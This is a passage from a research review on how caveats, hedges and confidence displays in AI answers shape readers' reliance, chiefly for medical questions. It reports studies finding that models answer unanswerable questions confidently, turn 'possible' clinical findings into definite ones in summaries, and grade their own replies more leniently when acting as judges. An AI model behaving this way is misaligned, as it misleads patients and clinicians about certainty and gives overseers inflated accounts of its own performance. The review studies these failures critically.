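People rated the medical answer lower than the other two whatever indicator it had, with accuracy ratings of 3.60 for medicine, 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues had found no study that varied the subject of the question, so this result begins to fill a gap. It doesn't show that medicine itself makes readers sceptical, because each subject had only one question, and far fewer people know the dose of labetalol than can check a force divided by a mass. The medical answer was also the only one that always ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional. That sentence may have lowered the ratings, but it couldn't help readers spot the overdose because it also appeared with the correct dose.

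Readers who notice a confidence figure may still misunderstand it. In interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to, although the label is meant to guide readers' own checking.

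### General warnings

General warnings are the easiest kind of caveat to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one study, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses about as often as those who didn't. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI influenced them as much as before. Blanchard and colleagues found more promise in descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail, which in one study helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

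Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report a more favourable result for general warnings in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in the jars. People answered on their own, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw the plain advice, and a second saw it with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context. A third saw it with improbable words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw an argument for the answer without the answer itself.

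These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| General disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A higher ratio means more appropriate reliance, that is, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, and it added almost no reading time. The other two changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but also seemed to make them follow right advice less often.

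This result is weak evidence for several reasons. The disclaimer had no such effect in the jar task. The ratio for the logic questions was one of 12 that the researchers compared with the plain version without correcting for the number of tests, so a single result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance. People's final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so the experiment measured whether people acted differently rather than whether they checked the advice.

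Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms. A warning that works at first but loses its effect with repetition would fit both their result and the weaker ones in the review.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim and colleagues tested hedges inside the answer. They asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

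| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Readers agreed with the AI significantly less often, and were significantly more accurate, when it hedged in the first person than when it gave plain answers. Impersonal hedges shifted both measures in the same direction, but not significantly. People who worked without the AI were the most accurate, mostly because the AI was wrong half the time.

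In this study, impersonal hedges seem to have made people doubt the answers they were attached to, while first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" seem to have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop. Among people who saw first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance. These within-group comparisons don't support the usual summary of the study, which is that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't.

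Two other results fit this reading. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% among people who saw only plain answers. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. The figures for wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so this reading is a hypothesis that needs its own test. If it holds, impersonal wording is better for a caveat about one claim, and first-person wording is better when people trust the system too much overall.

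Hedges also led to some checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, a hedge added about 23 seconds per question. But checking often failed. Nearly everyone in the group without AI searched the internet, and they still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

### Marking the doubtful part

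A hedge at the start of an answer leaves the reader to work out which part is in doubt. The evidence for highlighting the doubtful words instead is poor. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people spent significantly longer on highlighted advice than on plain advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. One likely reason is that the highlighting was based on token probabilities, which can be low just because the same fact can be worded in several ways.

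*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing a model's uncertainty. Its 192 participants were given eight medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' study, again with four wrong answers from the model (GPT-4o mini). One group saw no confidence information, and a second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. The fourth saw each word shaded by its uncertainty.

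People who saw shaded words agreed with the model on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% in the group with no information. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so the shading did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed. The result is the opposite of what Bo and colleagues found with a similar technique, which suggests that the effect of highlighting depends heavily on the task and the display.

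The argument diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a link in 31.8% of cases and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group with no information. Their searches were better targeted, since they searched for 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. It may also have looked like research somebody had already done. One participant said they didn't verify the answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

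No version improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%, and none changed the time people took. The study can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because a bar, a diagram and a heat map also differ in other ways, and the researchers calculated the scores differently for each. They note that such scores are often too high for wrong answers, so even a careful reader might have gained little from them.

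The most encouraging result comes from *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that picks out specific doubtful points in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two long answers as if preparing them for a teammate, and could check only five points in each. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence.

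| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time per check, from choosing an action to saving a judgement | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Checks spent on points with no error (out of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first three differences are significant and the last is not. With U-Lens, about 97% of people's checks were of real errors, compared with 65% with sentence labels. U-Lens users still misjudged more than a quarter of the points they checked.

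The extra detail had drawbacks. Eight of the 18 participants said the explanations contained too much or overlapped. Six worried that following the suggested points broke up their reading or led them to overlook the rest of the answer, which is a danger if the system misses an error. The researchers also avoided answers with almost no errors, so a reviewer of a mostly correct answer might make more unnecessary checks. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

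### The same hedge in different languages

Most of these experiments used English, but Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and people chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. This design isolates the effect of a phrase, but it measures the intention to check rather than actual checking.

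Weak and moderate expressions in French and German had about the same effect as in English. In Japanese, people relied more on answers with any expression of certainty or doubt. This cancels the apparent safeguard of models hedging more in Japanese. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to state how sure it was, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, while over 90% in English and French were moderate or strong.

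The researchers estimate the risk from confident errors by multiplying two rates, the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong and the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on. For GPT-4o, the results are

English: 11.3% × 66.3% = 7.5%

Japanese: 14.9% × 78.9% = 11.7%

Both rates are higher in Japanese, but the difference in error rates contributes somewhat more to the gap than the difference in how often readers rely on answers. Multiplying the rates also requires assuming that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which the experiment couldn't test because participants didn't see the answers.

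Rathi and colleagues treat the weaker effect of Japanese hedges as a danger, but it may also be a sensible response to the language. Earlier research they cite found that Japanese speakers routinely use words for "I think" and "maybe", so these words may tell readers little, much like a warning on every answer. Either way, a developer who translates an English hedge literally may produce a weaker warning. The effect of a stated reason, such as "your tool may open a transaction", should depend less on such conventions, though nobody in these studies tested that.

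### Scoped limitations against vague disclaimers

None of these studies compares readers who saw a scoped limitation with readers who saw a vague disclaimer on the same answer. The closest is U-Lens, which shows readers the claim in doubt, the reason for the doubt and a next step. But its comparison group saw support labels on each sentence, which are more specific than a general warning. U-Lens also differs from those labels in several ways, so the gain could have come from the ranking alone.

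Warren and colleagues included a caveat that falls between the two types. Some readers of the gardening answer saw a note that few sources gave the same instructions, with advice to double-check. The note gives a reason and a next step but doesn't name a claim. People who saw source icons with this kind of language, whether confident or doubtful, rated themselves highest on having enough information to judge the answer. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the doubtful wording couldn't have helped because the researchers used it on right and wrong answers alike.

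The evidence for scoped limitations is indirect. General warnings have had weak effects, descriptions of where an AI fails have worked better, and U-Lens saved time and reduced unnecessary checks. These results come from different tasks and different people, so subtracting one effect from another would be a mistake. A correct scoped limitation probably helps readers check the right thing. It is much less clear whether it also makes more readers check or leads them to better decisions.

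Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show readers right and wrong answers, each in four versions: with no caveat, a vague disclaimer, a correct scoped limitation or a scoped limitation about the wrong claim. The last version matters because some U-Lens users read the unmarked parts less carefully. The test would also need a vague disclaimer padded to the length of the scoped limitation, which is usually much longer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident, so a scoped limitation might increase trust because of its length rather than its content. Logs of what people opened, concluded and finally did would cover three of the four outcomes. Asking people how likely the answer is to be right would cover the fourth, doubt.

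### Over-reliance and rejected right answers

Any caveat that makes readers doubt wrong answers will probably make them doubt some right ones. Kim and colleagues found that an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong, from 32.8% to 48.0%, but lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right, from 94.8% to 83.1%. First-person hedges had smaller effects, raising accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowering it by 3.0 points when it was right.

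If w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the net change in readers' accuracy on those answers is

w × gain − (1 − w) × loss

In the experiment, w was 50%, because the researchers added hedges without regard to whether the answer was right. The formula gives a rough estimate of the results for other values of w. The first and last rows below use the invented model from earlier, which gets 20% of its answers wrong.

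| Where the hedge appears | Share wrong | Impersonal hedge | First-person hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 20% | −6.3 points | −0.7 points |
| At random, as in the experiment | 50% | +1.8 points | +2.7 points |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 60% | +4.4 points | +3.8 points |

On these figures, an impersonal hedge helps only if more than about 43% of the answers that contain it are wrong, and a first-person hedge only if more than about 26% are. A model that hedges everything would make its readers less accurate, and the harm would grow as the model improved, since more of the hedged answers would be right. Readers would probably learn to ignore the hedge, which would limit the harm but also remove the benefit.

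The calculation is only illustrative, because it relies on exploratory estimates from groups of fewer than 100 people and leaves out any effect of first-person hedges on the unhedged answers around them. It also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. For the person with the headache, rejecting a correct "yes, you can take these" means a longer headache, while accepting a wrong one could mean liver damage. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even point for the impersonal hedge falls from 43% to about 7%, and the hedge can be worth using even if it causes a good deal of unnecessary doubt. The opposite applies when the right answer is "call an ambulance", because doubting it is then the more harmful mistake.

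## Caveats and uncertainty in medical answers

General warnings have become much rarer in models' medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* tested 17 models on 500 questions based on common internet searches, asking each model every question three times. It counted only explicit statements about the model itself, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to see a doctor.

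| Models released in | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the table compares older models with newer ones and doesn't show how the answers users saw changed over four years. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The 2024 figure comes mostly from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which put a disclaimer on 57.2% of its answers. The other eight models must have averaged only about 1%, so disclaimers were already rare in most of the 2024 models.

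The researchers also showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, put disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%, so the published figure probably excludes Gemini. The share of image answers with a disclaimer therefore fell perhaps by half, rather than by a factor of almost 20.

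Disclaimer rates didn't closely match the danger to the patient. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer on 80.7% of its mental-health answers but on only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. Across all 17 models, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medication. However, models added disclaimers more often for high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer. More accurate image models used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models also tend to be more accurate, so this doesn't show that models omit disclaimers when they are more likely to be right.

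### Referrals in mental-health answers

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of 41 models, gives a very different impression. The researchers wrote 19 mental-health cases, most of them about a specific condition such as depression or insomnia. They wrote three versions of each case, with a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative and a person describing themselves. They paired each version with each of five questions, such as "What would you recommend for me?", and sent every combination to each model three times, which produced 35,055 answers.

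A judge model found that 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional and 11% disclaimed medical competence. Models referred caregivers and patients to a professional in 95% of answers, and clinicians in 66%. Disclaimers followed the same pattern, at 14% and 6%. These are the rates for some of the newest models in the audit:

| Model | Refers clinicians | Refers patients | Disclaimer to clinicians | Disclaimer to patients |
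|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 93% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 84% | 100% | 0% | 4% |

The 11% average describes few models well. Twenty-one of the 41 models disclaimed competence in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

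Models may refer patients more often than clinicians because the patients have not yet been diagnosed, which would be sensible, rather than because the models adjust to the reader's expertise. In the 17 cases that described a condition, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, but the patient's version named it in only seven. The 85% may also be somewhat high. In a sample of answers that people also checked, the judge found a referral in 85% and the human coders in 74%, and the coders often disagreed with one another about what counted.

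The 85% doesn't contradict the earlier decline, because it counts advice that the older study excluded. The 11% is more comparable to the older study's 0.97%, but it isn't evidence of a recovery, because the studies used different questions, sets of models and detection methods. GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested in both studies, and its rate on mental health was 80.7% in one and between 4% and 24% in the other, depending on who was asking. Since the same model's rate can differ that much between studies, comparing the two averages gives almost no evidence of change over time.

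Neither study shows whether the caveats were useful, because neither checked whether caveats appeared more often on wrong answers. Flathers and colleagues deliberately had no answer key, since experts often disagree about treatment. But a referral that appears on 95% of answers can't be much of a warning about any one of them. Suppose that 20% of the answers to patients are wrong. Even if every wrong answer included a referral, and only right answers lacked one, an answer with a referral would have a 20/95 = 21% chance of being wrong. (Advice to see a professional may still be good advice, of course. It just doesn't identify the doubtful answers.)

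The audit also found caveats tied to particular treatments. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for generalized anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug wasn't a first choice. These caveats would fit most answers about benzodiazepines, so they aren't fully tailored to the patient, but they give the reader much more information than a referral does.

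### Should disclaimers be mandatory?

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* recommends a disclaimer on every medical output, because people may mistake fluent answers for advice that a clinician has approved, and so delay treatment or treat themselves badly. This danger remains even when a model is very accurate, since it can't replace a doctor who examines the patient. A fixed disclaimer would also be easy to enforce, because a regulator could search for the words.

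Flathers and colleagues consider a stricter policy in which the model would always disclaim competence, refer the user elsewhere, and never recommend a treatment. They think this is probably not the best approach, because people can easily find the same information through a web search. They also see problems with giving full answers to clinicians and only referrals to everyone else. A model would have to guess from the text who is asking, and people could fool it or get worse answers because of how they write. They favour cautious educational answers for everybody, with frequent audits.

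Their results show that patients can miss hearing about a treatment when a model refers them to a doctor instead of informing them. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to do, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, models recommended it in 79% of answers, so they could usually connect the drug with the patient's description but usually didn't bring it up unprompted. A patient who has never heard of the drug doesn't know to ask about it. However, the drug is a stimulant and carries serious risks for people with similar conditions such as bulimia, so there is a case for letting a doctor raise it.

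This is mostly an argument against replacing information with warnings, and a company could include both. A better objection to requiring a disclaimer on every answer is that general warnings have had weak effects on readers, and one notice in the interface can tell newcomers what kind of system they are using. The researchers who want disclaimers also want them to adapt to the severity of the case and the risk of misunderstanding. A warning that adapted well would be close to a scoped limitation, and regulators couldn't check for it by searching for a set phrase.

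### Medical questions with no right answer

Recent models' stated confidence is often close to their accuracy on ordinary exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (0.060) and GPT-4o the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident.

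The average expected calibration error (ECE) across the models ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The researchers didn't control for how hard the questions were, so the subject itself may not be the cause of this difference. Because ECE also counts answers on which a model was too cautious, an ECE of 0.10 doesn't support their suggestion that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong.

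Exam questions always list a right answer among the options, unlike questions from patients. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested twelve models on the MetaMedQA benchmark, where the right answer is sometimes missing. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 1,373 questions, each with six options that include "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer". Some questions are ambiguous or malformed, and others concern the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. All twelve models did badly at recognizing what they couldn't know, and the best, GPT-4o, had a success rate of 3.7%. The models also gave confident answers even when the right option was missing.

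*Could you be wrong* (2025), which reports that figure, disputes the conclusion that the models lack self-knowledge. It describes a model that recognized a question about the invented organ as hypothetical and could explain the real medicine behind its choice. A good student might also reason by analogy in an exam. But a multiple-choice answer has no room for this explanation, and a patient who got only the answer would not know that the organ was fictional.

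*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with two newer models:

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognized that the right answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognized that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

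GPT-5.5 did much better, but it still tried to answer 44% of the unanswerable questions. Its ECE was low despite this because most of the questions were ordinary. Some of the gain over the 2025 results may come from the set-up rather than the models. GPT-4.1 nano is a small, weak model, yet its score on unanswerable questions was seven times GPT-4o's in the original study. The new prompt also included a question about whether more information was needed, which may have encouraged models to look for gaps.

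In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, and replaced the right answer to each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing that option as a correct abstention.

| Model | Abstained | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
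|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 97% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but was much less likely to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% when the correct answers were removed, so its confidence score reflected some doubt even when it picked an answer. Which model is safer depends on whether the reader sees that score.

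The test is also unfair in one respect. The questions gave enough information for a diagnosis, so a model that worked out the right one but couldn't find it on the list had no accurate option.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, worded the option more fairly, as "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models that such an option might apply. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, Gemini 3.5 Flash still chose a wrong answer 6% of the time, Grok 4.3 11%, GPT-5.5 12% and Claude Opus 4.8 18%. On questions from MedMCQA, the models chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails*. Newer models, the hint in the prompt and the fairer wording could each explain part of the difference.

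### When facts about the patient are missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the questions without changing the answers. In the strongest warning, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if unsure. Confidence fell only slightly, from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o. The largest drop was four percentage points, for GPT-4o mini.

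The researchers conclude that models don't take in signals of uncertainty. But the warnings were false, since the questions were as complete as before, and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 got 83% right without the warning and 84% with the strongest one, so a model was right to keep its confidence. The serious problem in these results is Mistral-7B's overconfidence before any warning. It stated 99% confidence on the plain questions and got half of them right.

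A better test is to remove facts that matter to the diagnosis. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases in which an older patient's memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type disease or depression. Some cases left out useful facts, such as a relative's account or the results of cognitive tests. GPT-4.1 nano was less confident when facts were missing. With moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease, its confidence fell from 85% in clear cases to 69% in incomplete ones, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 78%.

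The model did worse with conflicting evidence. In cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease and some signs of depression, it was 73% confident and right 44% of the time, though this comes from only three cases with three prompts each. When the evidence favoured neither diagnosis, its confidence was between 64% and 71%, although it should be 50% when two diagnoses are equally likely. In every one of those trials it also reported that it needed more information, which was a more useful caveat than the percentage.

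Patients don't usually present two labelled options, so Afrasyab also tested open conversation. He took 50 conversations from HealthBench, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had models from four companies judge whether each reply acknowledged the gap, qualified its answer or asked a question. These are the shares of replies that did none of this and answered as if nothing were missing:

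| Model | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by the other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 looks about twice as safe when it grades itself, partly because it was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for this leniency, Afrasyab estimates that it gave its own replies a bonus of about 10 percentage points, but with only 50 conversations the bonus could be due to chance.

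On a sample of 50 replies, two independent clinicians were stricter overall than the four judges, approving 52% and 70% while the judges approved between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges approved.

The deletions were crude, so the exact rates are hard to interpret. Of the 33 different shortened messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word. Afrasyab counted 14 that could still be answered safely and seven that were writing or administrative tasks. A model that replies "your message seems to have been cut off" has detected a broken sentence, which is easier than detecting that a patient hasn't mentioned their kidney disease.

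More information about a patient can make a model more likely to invent missing facts. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's records didn't contain, so the right answer was always that the information was insufficient. The models gave that answer 88% to 99% of the time when they had only the most recent visit, but 70% to 91% of the time when they had the full record. A long record probably contains more facts that resemble the missing one, so a doctor who uploads a patient's whole history may need to check the model's answers more carefully.

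These calibration tests cover only models released by July 2026. The mental-health audit includes later models but doesn't grade their answers. Outside medicine, Sánchez added irrelevant files to the financial documents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol still stated about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers, of which 81% were right. This result is a reason to test newer models on incomplete patient records, but it doesn't predict how they would perform.

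### Rewriting "possible" as "definite"

In much of medicine, the model only has to convey uncertainty that a doctor has already expressed. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 uses of phrases such as "likely" or "cannot exclude" that show how certain a finding is. They sorted the phrases into five levels, from "certain absent" to findings mentioned only as something to check. Three models then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

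| | Clinician summary | Patient version |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that the model kept | 50–55% | 33–48% |
| Kept findings with the same level of certainty | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Kept findings rewritten as definite | 38–42% | 43–45% |
| Same level of certainty, after an instruction to preserve it | 56–63% | 43–48% |

The ranges cover Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. Of the findings they kept, the models made about 40% sound definite and only 1% to 2% sound less certain than the original. Only 11% to 18% of the marked findings reached the patient with the same level of certainty (the product of the first two rows for each model). A summary should leave some things out, but a patient can't tell when the word "possible" has been dropped from a finding that was kept.

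Gemini identified the right level of certainty in 78% of cases when asked directly, so the models seem to lose these phrases mainly because they are writing for brevity and simplicity, not because they can't interpret them. An explicit instruction to keep hedged statements hedged is easy to add and clearly helps, but even with it, the models changed or lost the level of certainty in more than a third of the findings they kept.

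The true rate of distortion may be lower, because the benchmark relies on lists of set phrases and a plain-language version such as "the scan couldn't tell us" may not match any of them. Reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of the marked phrases correct. More than a third of the phrases state that something is definitely absent, so the results aren't only about doubt.

### How clinicians edit AI drafts

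Doctors who review the text can restore lost hedges. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. They compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts from University of California clinics with the versions clinicians signed.

When clinicians reworded drafts, they added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all the hedges from 3,135. If only hedges that affect a statement's certainty are counted, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. About 90% of sections had no such edit. The researchers conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts more uncertain.

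The AI's wording may contain more hedges largely because it is longer. The reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, but the published averages work out to about 3.0 hedges per 100 words in the clinicians' wording and 2.9 in the AI's. The list of hedges also includes "or" and "if", and it has 386 terms for uncertainty but only 46 for certainty.

The individual substitutions are better evidence because they don't depend on length. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, the most common substitution, and "likely" to "possible" 20 times. The reverse changes aren't among the ten most common. This supports the researchers' conclusion, but the effect is small, at 91 edits in 62,811 sections.

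Nobody checked whether the edits made the notes more accurate. A clinician may write "possibly" because the test results are unclear, or because the word gives some protection in a lawsuit. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians gave legal protection as one reason for phrases such as "low suspicion". Dermatologists tended to make drafts less certain, while endocrinologists tended to make them more certain. Training a model to imitate these edits would teach it each specialty's habits along with any real corrections.

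### A scan that doesn't settle the question

One sentence in *Possible or Definite?* shows how much can depend on a hedge. A radiologist reports that the contrast dye was badly timed and that "no large central filling defect is seen, but pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded". A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs, and a filling defect is the gap a clot leaves in the dye.

Suppose the patient came to hospital with sudden breathlessness after a long flight, and a model summarizes the report for the doctor on the next shift.

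| Summary | What the next doctor is likely to do |
|---|---|
| "CT: no pulmonary embolism." | Look for another cause, and perhaps send the patient home |
| "CT: pulmonary embolism." | Give blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, for a clot that nobody has seen |
| "CT: no clot seen. Interpret with caution." | Look up the original report, or do nothing |
| "CT: no large central clot, but the dye was badly timed, so it could have missed a smaller one. Embolism not ruled out." | Arrange another test, and decide whether to treat the patient in the meantime |

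Only the last summary gives the doctor a reason to repeat the scan or choose a different one, such as a lung scan that doesn't need the same dye. The doctor needs to know why the result is uncertain, because if the scan had been technically perfect and the radiologist had hesitated over a faint shadow, a second radiologist's opinion might be more useful than a second scan. The summary shouldn't choose the treatment, because that also depends on how ill the patient is and how easily they bleed, which the report doesn't cover.

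### An emergency where hedging does harm

Suppose someone writes: "One side of my dad's face has dropped and he can't lift his arm. It started 20 minutes ago. Should we wait and see if it passes?"

A heavily hedged answer would be: "I'm not a doctor, but this could have several causes, including a migraine, a facial nerve problem or possibly a stroke. If the symptoms continue, consider seeking medical advice." Each statement is defensible, but the answer could still leave the man disabled because it suggests waiting to see whether the symptoms continue, which is what the family was asking about. Brain tissue dies while an artery is blocked, and doctors can usually give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours after symptoms start.

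A better answer would be: "Call an ambulance now, even if he starts to feel better. These are warning signs of a stroke. Tell the crew when the symptoms started, and don't give him anything to eat or drink."

The model may be quite unsure that this is a stroke, but it can still be sure that the family should call. Let p be the chance of a stroke, B the benefit of calling early if it is one, and C the cost of calling if it isn't. Calling is the better choice when

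p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If calling during a stroke does 50 times as much good as a needless call does harm, the family should call whenever the chance of a stroke is above 1/51, or about 2%. A model's estimate of 60% is far above that threshold, but if the answer opens with that number, a frightened reader may take it as doubt about whether to call.

A disclaimer at the start of the answer also delays the instructions, because the family has to read about the model first. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* reports a low rate of disclaimers on emergency questions, 4.8%, which is therefore not clearly a fault. If the model mentions doubt about the diagnosis, it can do so after the instruction and present the doubt as a reason to act: "It may turn out to be something else, but only a hospital can tell."

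## Caveats and uncertainty in security answers

A developer who runs a wrong database command usually finds out quickly, but insecure code can work normally for years before an attacker finds the flaw. Because the developer may never learn which of a model's security answers were wrong, any doubt the model expresses in those answers matters more.

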